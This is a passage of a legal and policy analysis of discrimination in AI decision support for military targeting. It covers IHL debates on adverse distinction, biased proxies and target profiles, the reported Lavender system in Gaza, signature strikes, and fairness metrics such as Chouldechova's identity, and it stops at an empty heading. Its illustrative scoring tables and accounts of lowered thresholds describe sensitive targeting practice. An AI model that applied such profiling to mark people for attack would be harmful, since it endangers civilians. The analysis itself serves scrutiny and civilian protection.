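State practice is the weakest part of the case that the ban covers targeting. Canada's military manual calls non-discrimination an operational principle and requires its forces to apply the law of armed conflict without adverse distinction. SIPRI cites this manual and a French one as recognising the rule in general, not as applying it to targeting. In 2006 and 2007 the UN General Assembly called on Myanmar to stop military operations targeting civilians in ethnic areas. The resolutions are weak evidence that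 discrimination was a separate wrong, because such operations are unlawful whoever the civilians are.

Scholars have given the wider reading more support than states have. Sandra Krähenmann suggests that the ban could work as an "umbrella" over all of IHL, including the rules on attacks. Marco Sassòli argues that attackers must protect civilian women and men in the same way, and Alice Priddy makes a similar argument for people with disabilities. Dvaladze would interpret all the main rules on hostilities in line with the ban. Two of the lawyers who discussed his book agree that an attack can be discriminatory: Mona Rishmawi, formerly of the UN human rights office, and Nelly Kamunde of Kenya.

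### The argument that it does not

The narrower reading also begins with the ICRC's study. Its editors, Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, put Rule 88 in a chapter called *Fundamental Guarantees*. The introduction to that chapter applies the guarantees to civilians who are in the power of a party to the conflict and take no direct part in hostilities, and to people who are out of the fight. A family in a house across the front line is in neither group, because the attacking party does not have them in its power and they were never fighters.

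Additional Protocol I supports the same conclusion. Its drafters included the ban in the articles on the wounded, on relief supplies and on people in a party's power, but left it out of the articles on attacks, where they evidently could have included it. When states mention the ban, they are also generally discussing people they hold or people who can no longer fight.

Breitegger, following Dvaladze, thinks it would be difficult, if not impossible, to show in practice that an attack was disproportionate in a discriminatory way. An investigator would have to compare it with a similar attack on a similar target near a different group, and would need to know what military advantage each commander expected at the time. Outsiders rarely have that information.

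These arguments are weaker than they first appear. The study's chapter heading and the wording of Rule 88 come from the same two editors, so neither can establish what states have accepted. The protocol's articles on attacks already protect every civilian, so it may be silent because the drafters saw no need to add that they do so equally. The difficulty of proving a violation also doesn't show that no rule exists.

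Timmermans reports that lawyers often state the narrow reading, but neither she nor SIPRI names a state that has rejected the wider one or a scholar who has argued against it in detail. The narrow reading seems to persist mainly because governments have not addressed the question. Breitegger describes the question as under "ongoing examination", and SIPRI recommends that states publish their interpretations. The arguments for the wider reading are stronger, but there is too little state practice for a military lawyer to treat it as settled law.

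Human rights law also bans discrimination, and it continues to apply in armed conflict alongside IHL. But states disagree about whether they owe human rights duties to foreigners whom they bomb without controlling the territory, so a claimant relying on this ban would face a similar dispute.

### Two hard cases

Some armed forces have treated men of fighting age as fighters by default. A model can instead count being male as one piece of evidence among many. An imagined district of 10,000 adults, half of them men, has 200 fighters, 190 of whom are men. A man there is 19 times as likely as a woman to be a fighter, so a model trained on accurate records will raise every man's score, even though 96 per cent of the men are civilians.

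If this model flags a civilian man but not a civilian woman with the same phone records and movements, he is worse off than someone in a similar situation, and sex is a listed ground. Whether this is discrimination then depends on whether the difference in treatment has an objective justification.

One defence of the model is that the statistic is true, so its users can't fairly be accused of simple prejudice. Some of SIPRI's experts also stressed that IHL gives armed forces broad discretion in designing target profiles. But Dvaladze argues that attackers need verified information about a person's status, function or actual conduct, and being male is none of these. Timmermans considers it direct discrimination to mark people as targets because they are male. It also violates the protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

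If being male were enough to make someone a target, the profile would mark about 25 civilians for every fighter, which no discretion could justify. Where sex is one of thirty inputs, an analyst can delete it from a flagged man's record and run the model again. If he stays above the threshold, the other evidence was enough to flag him. If he drops below it, he was flagged because he is a man, which looks arbitrary, since nothing he did explains why a woman with the same record would not be flagged. The check is imperfect because other inputs, such as the pitch of a voice on the phone, can stand in for sex.

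If sex is removed from the model but it must still flag the same number of people, it will replace some of the men with women who are much less likely to be fighters, and the number of civilians flagged may well rise. The better remedy is to require more evidence about each person before flagging them, and to accept that the model will find fewer fighters.

Sex can also distort the estimate of civilian harm. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of hostilities, has argued that commanders need not weigh all civilians alike, and that they would not equate men killed in a bar with children killed in a kindergarten. Timmermans accepts that an armed force may set itself stricter limits to spare children, but she considers it adverse distinction to leave a group out of the calculation altogether. By that standard, a tool that counted only women and children as civilians would make an adverse distinction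 against men.

The other hard case comes from SIPRI, which imagines a decision support system that systematically overlooks a minority when it assesses how many civilians are present. Suppose the tool detects 95 per cent of the majority's members but only 60 per cent of the minority's, because its training data contained few images of the minority's clothing and homes. Two apartment blocks, each with 20 residents, stand beside equally valuable targets. The tool counts 19 people in the majority's block and 12 in the minority's. A commander could reasonably call off the first strike and approve the second.

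Nobody gave the tool an instruction about ethnicity, so any discrimination here is indirect. The minority's residents are worse off than people in the same position next door, and the difference follows ethnic lines. As a justification, having too few pictures sounds a lot like administrative inconvenience. The armed force would have a better justification if it could not have obtained the data, or if it had compensated by sending a drone to observe the block or adding a margin to the count. Kamunde allows for such circumstances when unequal effects are outside an attacker's means and control.

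The comparison is also easier to make for software than for the attacks in Breitegger's objection, which each have their own target and circumstances. A tester can run a detection tool on recordings from two neighbourhoods with known numbers of residents and compare the results before anyone plans a strike. This can show that the tool treats the groups unequally, but not that a particular attack did.

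### What the ban would add

In both cases, the rules on distinction and precautions already provide much of the protection. SIPRI argues that the duty of constant care obliges states to prevent discriminatory effects in targeting even if the ban on adverse distinction does not apply. One could therefore reasonably ask whether the dispute matters. The law professor Peter Westen raised a general version of this objection in the 1980s, when he called equality an "empty idea" that adds little to people's other rights.

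Vanessa Murphy, an ICRC legal adviser who took part in the discussion with Dvaladze, replies that a ban on discrimination prohibits some conduct that all the other rules combined do not. One can test this claim by imagining a commander who can attack a depot from the north or the south. Either approach would put about five civilians at risk, but the northern one endangers one religious group and the southern one endangers another. The expected harm is proportionate in both cases, and neither route is safer. If the commander always chooses the southern approach out of contempt for the people there, it is hard to find a breach of distinction, proportionality or precautions, and only a ban on discrimination clearly prohibits this choice.

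If an attack is already unlawful, the ban on discrimination could add a second charge. In an example Kamunde discusses from Dvaladze's book, Soviet aircraft in Afghanistan in 1984 punished people in areas of strong resistance by bombing their fields. One charge would be for attacking civilian property, and the other for singling out those civilians.

For developers, the largest change would be in testing, because good average performance would no longer be enough. SIPRI already suggests that weapons reviews, in which states check a new weapon's legality, could test for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups. If the ban governed attacks, states would find it much harder to treat such tests as optional. Commanders might also have to change how they warn civilians, because a radio message does not reach deaf people and may not give older people enough time to escape.

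In the imagined town, the ban would help some of the 500 civilians whom a tool wrongly marked because they used prepaid phone cards. The SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo note that these cards may be especially common among migrant workers. If most of the 500 were migrants, or poor, they could claim indirect discrimination on grounds of national origin or wealth, but the ban would not help them if they had only the phone cards in common.

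Equality also does not guarantee protection. An armed force could close the gap between the two apartment blocks by degrading its tool until it missed 40 per cent of the people in each. That would end the discrimination but endanger more people, so the ban could only supplement the duty to take precautions.

### Mitigating bias or eliminating discrimination

Military AI policies mostly promise to minimise or mitigate bias. In *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, Kgomosotho (2025) argues that this vocabulary weakens the law. Treaties such as the international convention on racial discrimination require states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination, and Kgomosotho regards that duty as absolute. The paper is a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched.

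The objection is mainly that "mitigation" treats a prohibition as a matter of degree, as if some discrimination were acceptable once a government had made an effort, and that it replaces a duty to achieve a result with a duty to follow a procedure. A state could then keep using a discriminatory system by showing that it was less biased than the previous version. Kgomosotho extends the objection to IHL, arguing that the Geneva Conventions do not allow partial compliance. Kgomosotho also applies it to the conduct of hostilities, but does not address the dispute over whether the ban on discrimination covers them.

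SIPRI reports wide agreement that no AI system will ever be entirely free of bias. Bruun and Bo call removing all bias "a nearly impossible task" and recommend reducing the risks instead. In their view, mitigation may be a legal obligation, because IHL requires armed forces to minimise harm to civilians.

Separating bias from discrimination resolves much of the disagreement. Bias is a property of a system, while an armed force discriminates when it treats people differently without an adequate reason. A state can own a biased tool and not discriminate with it, for instance by refusing to use the civilian counter wherever the minority lives. Engineers may be unable to remove every bias, but no treaty obliges a state to use AI, so a tool's unfixable flaws cannot excuse discriminatory attacks. Kgomosotho is right on this point, and "mitigation", though a fair description of an engineer's work,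 poorly states what the law demands.

But Kgomosotho goes too far in suggesting that a system must be free of bias before its use can be lawful. The four-part test allows justified differences, so not every unequal error rate is discrimination. Human analysts have prejudices too, and Kamunde observes that machines don't tire and can be audited. If a flawed tool overlooked fewer members of the minority than the analysts it replaced, banning it for its remaining bias would leave those people worse off.

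### Discrimination by design

Most of the policy texts also limit themselves to unintended bias. But at a UN side event that SIPRI and Germany hosted in October 2025, Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, warned that a machine's bias might be deliberate, because someone could program it to target people with certain markers or identities (*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, 2025). SIPRI's definition of bias excludes such a system, but Bruun and Bo's summary of the same research covers it, because they wrote "often unintentionally".

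Acheson's evidence shows that institutions deliberately choose identity criteria, though mostly outside weapons. The examples include surveillance of trans people based on their clothing and predictive policing that relies on racial profiling, but no weapon built to attack an ethnic group. The closest wartime example is Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants. According to press reports that Acheson cites, human supervisors checked only that the selected target was male. Acheson describes categorising all men as militants as gender-based violence. The reported check treated being male as confirmation that a target was a militant, but it applied only to people the software had already selected.

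A system designed to attack people for their identity would discriminate directly, and its attacks on civilians would be unlawful however lawyers resolve the dispute over adverse distinction. Tests of its outputs might not reveal the discrimination, because a system that flags exactly the people its designers wanted will look accurate by their standard. A reviewer would have to read the target profile and the instructions to staff, and ask why each criterion was included.

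## How civilians are mistaken for fighters

A target profile describes the features a machine uses to identify a lawful target. The profile can be simple if fighters wear uniforms, but if they dress like everyone else, developers have to choose proxy indicators, label past cases and train a model on them. The model then scores the population, someone sets a threshold, and an officer approves or rejects the people above it as targets. Any of these steps can mislabel a civilian as a fighter, and early mistakes are hard to spot later.

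### From a phone record to a target

Suppose an army is fighting insurgents in a rural border province and wants software to identify them among the residents. The developers could start with two proxies that SIPRI discusses: using prepaid phone cards and moving around in armed groups. An Israeli intelligence commander proposed more in a 2021 book about building a "target machine". *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reports that these included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

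Using prepaid phone cards, often changing handset or address, and carrying a rifle can all have innocent explanations, which tend to apply to the same people. A migrant farm worker may buy prepaid cards because he has no local bank account, replace his handset often because he buys cheap ones, and move with the harvest. On his day off he may hunt with friends, or take a rifle to a wedding where guests fire into the air. The first three habits follow from his being poor and far from home, and the rifle is a local custom, but together they look like four pieces of evidence that he is a fighter.

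Fighting also changes how civilians behave. Bombing drives families to new addresses, and an Israeli source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians in wartime change phones "all the time", lose them or give them to relatives. The longer the war lasts, the more civilians will match a profile that counts new phones and addresses as suspicious. SIPRI calls this kind of mismatch between training data and actual conditions "data drift".

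Indicators for buildings have the same weakness. Experts at SIPRI's workshop discussed a munition that looks for temporary command centres. They warned that software without suitable training data might mistake local religious practices around a building for enemy activity.

A model also needs past cases that someone has already labelled, and prejudice can affect the labels. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) gives the example of a system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is "extreme". Careless record-keeping can also make labels wrong. An intelligence source who accompanied troops in Gaza said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. One battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians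 and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed. An unarmed person can still belong to an armed group, so this doesn't prove that the unarmed people were civilians. There is no sign that anyone trained a model on these records, but a model that did learn from them would associate the habits of the people soldiers had shot with terrorists.

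During training, the software finds combinations of features that separate the labelled fighters from everyone else in the data, whether or not those features make military sense. In the *Responsible AI Symposium* of the Lieber Institute at West Point, Juliette François-Blouin describes a system trained on photographs in which weapons appear mainly with Middle Eastern men. The system may learn to respond to a person's ethnicity or sex instead of the weapon. Small groups face a further problem because models tend to recognise the rarest classes in their data least well. If the data include few migrant workers confirmed to be civilians, the model can't learn that prepaid cards are weak evidence that a migrant worker is a fighter.

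The trained model then scores the population. Real systems may use hundreds of features, but an invented one with four is enough to show the mechanism:

| Feature | Points | Insurgent | Farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prepaid phone cards | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Changed handset in the past three months | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes about in a group carrying rifles | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Has phoned a known insurgent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
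| Total | 100 | 100 | 70 |

With a threshold of 80 points, the software flags only the insurgent, but with a threshold of 65 it also flags the worker. If the worker once phoned a shopkeeper who turns out to be an insurgent, that call gives the worker the last 30 points, and no threshold can separate the two men.

An officer who reviews the result may notice that the man is a labourer with a hunting rifle. But François-Blouin warns of "interpretation bias", in which operators treat a flag as a finding that the person belongs to the group, when it should only prompt a check. Bode and Bhila are concerned about systems that keep learning from their users. Once officers have approved several suspects from one neighbourhood, such a system may treat those approvals as evidence, including the mistaken ones, and flag more people who resemble the suspects.

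### The cadet experiment

The people who approve targets have biases too. Fleming and colleagues looked for such a bias in a 2009 experiment with 37 male cadets at Norwich University, a military college in Vermont. Each cadet saw a picture of a person, followed briefly by a gun or a tool, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. The researchers recorded reaction times, errors, brain activity and pupil size.

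After seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing, the cadets responded to guns more quickly and accurately, but they also mistook tools for guns more often. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review of research in this area, describes this as a greater bias towards classifying objects as guns after seeing these men. This is much like lowering the threshold for calling something a gun, which catches more real guns but also produces more false alarms.

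The pictures of Middle Eastern men also made the cadets' pupils widen, which the researchers took as a sign of perceived threat. A picture of Osama bin Laden had the largest effect. Cadets whose pupils widened more made more false positive errors. Cadets who made fewer errors showed a stronger brain signal after a mistake, which the researchers interpreted as better self-control.

According to François-Blouin, the study's explanation was that long American wars in the Middle East had exposed cadets to a specific group of fighters and so created a stereotype. That is plausible, but an experiment on cadets alone can't separate the effect of military exposure from the effect of what any American saw on television. A newer experiment, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested about 440 police officers and civilians. Participants responded faster and made fewer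 errors when an armed target was Arab than when he was white. The differences were small by the usual statistical standards.

Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of an intelligence office, because the participants made snap decisions about pictures and nobody's life depended on the answer. An analyst who spends an hour on a file works under very different conditions, though one who has a few seconds for each name is closer to the cadets' position.

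### Military-age men and signature strikes

American forces were profiling people by sex and age well before the current interest in AI targeting, using the category "military-age male" to look for insurgents hiding among civilians. In *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, Shoker (2020) examined the category's use under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Officials said they did not automatically assume such males were combatants, but Shoker argues that defence and intelligence staff relied on assumptions about sex, age, religion and race, and that the category eroded civilian protection. In an earlier doctoral thesis, Shoker (2018) attributed these practices to an elaborate bureaucracy, so replacing a few prejudiced analysts would not have ended them.

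The category was especially important for signature strikes, in which a drone crew attacks unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, lists travel, phone calls and location among the indicators for drone targets, and considers sex one of the most important. The exact standards remain unclear because the United States has disclosed little about these strikes.

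An attack can be lawful even if the attacker does not know the target's name. If a crew watches two strangers load a mortar and aim it at a village, the strangers are lawful targets because they are directly participating in hostilities. By contrast, a crew that attacks three men because they are driving at night on a road that insurgents use has seen nothing that shows what the men do, since farmers and smugglers use the road too. Knowing that the men are of fighting age narrows the possibilities a little, but does not establish whether any of them is a fighter.

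Officials also used the category when counting the dead. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government recorded all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths, a passage cited in an article on gender and the law of war that Martin reposted on a technology forum. AOAV cites Shoker's argument that being near a target incriminated only men and boys.

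Such a rule makes mistakes hard to detect. Suppose a strike on a house kills a known commander, three unidentified men and a woman. Under the reported rule, the official record lists four combatants and one civilian. Unless someone investigates the three men, they stay in the record as combatants, and the targeting method looks accurate. A model later trained on that record would learn to classify men who visit such houses as fighters.

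François-Blouin cites research that found US forces conducting drone attacks under both presidents had a lower threshold for killing men than women. A machine-learning system could reproduce this difference without anyone programming it to, because men make up most of the combatants in its training data.

### What officers said about Lavender

The most detailed public account of software that labels people as fighters is about Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war described Lavender anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024.

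According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It compared them with known members of the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in either group's military wing. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

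In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers had investigated each one first. It now decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, but its analysts could not individually investigate tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its widespread use.

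If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number may well have been higher, because the check was for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, while the legal test is whether a person has a combat function. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

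The threshold for attack also changed. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors constantly demanded more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system's lists began to include police officers and civil defence personnel. An error rate measured with one threshold and definition doesn't apply to lists produced with another.

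Sources said that Lavender sometimes wrongly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Before bombing a junior suspect's home, the army required only an estimate of civilian harm and a check that the suspect was male. It assumed that any woman flagged was an error, because the armed wings had no female members. B. said he contributed "zero added value as a human". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, usually enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's.

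This check could catch a phone that had passed to a militant's wife, but not one passed to his son or brother. B. said that phones handed to other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. One source also said that the system had marked some minors, because targets were usually over 17 but did not have to be.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The army then usually struck junior suspects with unguided bombs, which are cheaper but can bring down a whole building. If a man had been wrongly marked, the strike was therefore likely to kill his family as well.

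Two of the sources said that during the first weeks the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. On several occasions, the army reportedly authorised killing more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander. One source put the figure at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. By comparison, the American general Peter Gersten said that in the war against Islamic State the permitted number for a low-level commander was typically zero.

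All these limits depended on the label being right. If a man marked as a junior fighter was a civil defence worker, the strike on his home had no military target, and everyone it killed was a civilian.

Some officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that officers should spend their time verifying senior commanders and accept a margin of error for junior ones. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so there is no way to tell whether the software did better. The army could also have used Lavender to find suspects and then examined the evidence on each, as it had done with senior commanders in earlier wars.

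### The Israeli military's account

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), denies that its software selects targets autonomously and that it uses such tools unlawfully. In an article last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target.

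Under the IDF's procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must also weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior suspect would break that rule.

Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. The two accounts could both be accurate if staff departed from the procedures in the first weeks of the war, but they conflict on whether the army authorised those departures. They also differ on what Lavender is. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), an article on a legal blog, quotes the military's statement to the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database". But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data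 science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The footage shows that the army had software of the kind the officers described, but it doesn't establish that this software was Lavender.

Nobody has published Lavender's list, its ratings, its training data or the sample behind the 90 per cent figure, so all the numbers rest on anonymous testimony. It isn't possible to say how many of the dead the system had marked. The officers' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another said the list expanded a few weeks later to include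 everyone the system had marked.

In 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from a separate Israeli intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active members of the two groups' armed wings. The army confirmed that the database exists. If it is roughly right, Lavender's list of 37,000 people could in principle consist entirely of fighters, though the list's length doesn't show whether Lavender picked the right people.

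By May 2025 the same database listed about 8,900 of these people as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The reporters calculated from these figures that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Their sources said the database omits fighters the army could not identify by name, while the ministry's toll is probably also too low. The army did not dispute the findings at first, but later called the figures incorrect without explaining why. Even if the calculation is right, it doesn't measure misidentification, because bombs also kill civilians who live near a correctly identified fighter.

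Other reporting supports the general picture more than the details. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report, cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that its AI tools produce more targets faster without losing accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post described a reported debate among senior army officers about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

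Errors would matter less if the army found and corrected them during the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. The IDF says that it regularly updates the Lavender database and verifies its data. These updates are useful, but correcting a phone number in a database would not by itself stop a model from treating a second-hand phone as a sign of membership.

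### Surrender and disability

A system can also correctly identify someone as a fighter and still mark an unlawful target, if the person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software that selects people as targets therefore has to detect these conditions as well as identify fighters.

SIPRI's workshop considered a loitering munition that was trained to recognise arms held above the head and programmed not to attack anyone making this gesture. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. The designers had relied on one posture to detect surrender, which fighters can signal in other ways. Even within one culture, a man with a broken arm might be unable to raise both hands.

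More training data would help, but datasets contain few examples of surrender because it is rare compared with other actions in war. The participants broadly agreed that an armed force could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if the weapon's designers had not prepared it for culturally specific ways of surrendering. Some doubted that anyone should use autonomous weapons against people at all.

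Designers could instead make the weapon hold fire by default when a person's posture is ambiguous. This would spare more people who are trying to surrender, but it would also spare some fighters who are only crouching or reloading, and fighters who learned the rule could exploit it. Human soldiers face the same dilemma, but they can shout an order, wait for a reply and watch what the other person does next.

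Similar errors affect civilians with disabilities. A threat-detection system might treat shouting, or a failure to respond to a warning, as hostile. SIPRI points out that people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments may behave in these ways for reasons unrelated to the fighting, and that developers often lack data on their behaviour. For example, if a deaf man keeps walking towards a checkpoint after a loudspeaker has told him to stop, the software may classify him as an attacker.

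These mistakes may become more common as a war goes on. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict. A system trained on peacetime behaviour would therefore observe many more people whose reactions it was not trained to interpret.

### How general a target profile may be

Lawyers disagree about how specific a profile has to be before an armed force may rely on it. Some experts SIPRI cites think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which in their view requires assessing each person in context. Others hold that IHL leaves armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI acknowledges that the law does not expressly rule out using identity markers to identify combatants in wars between states.

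Uniforms provide the best support for broad discretion. A profile that covers anyone in the enemy army's uniform may describe hundreds of thousands of people, yet attacking them is usually lawful. So a profile isn't unlawful merely because it is general. But a uniform is good evidence that someone belongs to the enemy army, which makes them a lawful target in a war between states.

In a conflict with an insurgent group, people may be targeted only if they have a combat function or participate directly in hostilities, and using prepaid cards is weak evidence of either. Armed forces may have wide discretion over what evidence they gather, but they cannot change what it has to establish. Analysts can reasonably use a profile built from phone habits to decide whom to investigate, but a match with it is not enough to justify an attack. SIPRI similarly considers proxies that reflect stereotypes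 or oversimplify behaviour unlikely to be sufficient alone.

SIPRI also says that this discretion does not cover unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors, and that using them may violate IHL. An armed force's own test results therefore matter legally. Once an army has learned that its profile wrongly flags migrant workers, it can no longer call the next such mistake unforeseeable. According to the officers who described Lavender, the Israeli army knew both the approximate error rate and the kinds of people the system wrongly flagged. If they are right, broad discretion would be a weak defence.

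The army would have a better defence in arguing that the law requires feasible precautions, not certainty. All intelligence contains errors, and one of the officers argued that in war there is no time to investigate every target. That argument is persuasive when a rocket crew is about to fire, but much less so when software has tracked a suspect to his bed, because the army will probably still be able to find him after an analyst has read his file. If time is short only because commanders want thousands of targets at once, they can make checking feasible by asking for fewer.

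An autonomous weapon does not allow for that check, so its target profile has to be specific enough without it. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would therefore allow such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, which would rule out target profiles of people.

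## Measuring fairness when fighters are rare and the truth is uncertain

To find out whether a target profile treats civilians fairly, an armed force has to count the profile's errors and compare them between groups. Statisticians have several ways to do this, and they developed many of them for civilian software, such as tools that advise judges on bail. A profile can pass one of these tests and badly fail another, especially when fighters are much rarer in one place than in another.

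### Four fairness measures

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main fairness measures for software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. These measures also apply to targeting if "fighter" replaces "reoffender" and a flag replaces a high-risk score.

| Measure | What has to be the same in every group | Meaning in target identification |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all people the tool flags | Each district supplies suspects in proportion to its population |
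| Equal false positive rates | The share of civilians the tool flags | Every civilian runs the same risk of being mistaken for a fighter |
| Equal detection rates | The share of fighters the tool flags | Fighters are equally likely to be found wherever they live |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who are fighters | A flag is equally good evidence everywhere |

People can easily confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of civilians a tool wrongly flags, with the share of flagged people who are civilians. Even if a tool flags only 1 per cent of civilians, they can make up most of the people on its list, because most residents are civilians. The 90 per cent that Israeli officers reported for Lavender was its precision, the share of people it marked who were fighters, so it does not measure what share of Gaza's civilians the system wrongly marked.

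Equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions, where a society may want to select a similar share of each group. Chouldechova considers them hard to justify for predicting crime, and they make no sense in target identification. Whether someone is a fighter depends on what that person does, so there is no reason to flag the same share of people in every district. If one district has 20 times as many fighters as another, a tool can flag equal shares of both populations only by adding civilians to one list or leaving fighters off the other.

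### One tool in two districts

Suppose an army runs the same tool in two districts of 100,000 people each. Fighters make up 2 per cent of the population in the border district and 0.1 per cent in the coastal district. In both places the tool flags 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians.

| | Border district | Coastal district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 100 |
| Civilians | 98,000 | 99,900 |
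| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 | 999 |
| Selection rate | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 65% | 8% |

An auditor who compares error rates will find no difference between the districts. But a flagged person from the border has about a two in three chance of being a fighter, compared with one in twelve for a flagged person from the coast, only because the base rate of fighters is higher at the border.

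Equalizing selection rates would make things worse. To flag 2,780 people on the coast, as it does at the border, the tool would have to flag at least 2,680 civilians, since only 100 fighters live there. Cutting the border list to 1,089 names would leave at least 911 fighters unflagged.

Finding more of the fighters would hardly improve precision either. If the tool found all 100 fighters on the coast, precision there would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent, because the 999 civilians would still be on the list.

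### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that the base rate and the error rates of any such tool obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of civilians the tool flags.
- p is the base rate, the share of the population who are fighters.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the detection rate.

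Each factor on the right is a ratio of two counts. p/(1 − p) is the number of fighters per civilian in the population, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of civilians flagged per fighter flagged, and TPR is the number of fighters flagged per fighter in the population. When the factors are multiplied, the fighter counts cancel, leaving the number of civilians flagged per civilian in the population, which is the false positive rate.

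At the border, the tool flags 980 civilians and 1,800 fighters, or 0.54 civilians per fighter. For a flag to be equally good evidence on the coast, that ratio would have to be the same there. With the coastal base rate, the identity gives a false positive rate of 0.001/0.999 × 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.05 per cent. The rate would have to fall to that level from 1 per cent, and the tool could flag only 49 coastal civilians instead of 999.

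The tool therefore cannot have the same false positive rate, detection rate and precision in both districts. No tool can equalize all three unless it makes no mistakes or the districts have the same share of fighters, and an army cannot count on either.

Chouldechova worked this out to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones.

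With those base rates, equal precision and equal detection would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The same calculation gives a ratio of 20 between the border and the coast. The conflict between these fairness measures, which caused years of argument about American courts, is far more severe when an army looks for a few fighters in a large population.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. In Chouldechova's summary, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups. A calibrated score means the same thing in every district, so 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent in any district are fighters.

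The reason is again the base rate. If *a* is the average score of fighters and *b* the average score of civilians, a district's average score is p × a + (1 − p) × b, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a). If fighters have the same average score in both districts, border civilians must score about 20 times as high as coastal civilians on average, unless the tool is perfect and gives every civilian zero.

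### What a civilian could reasonably demand

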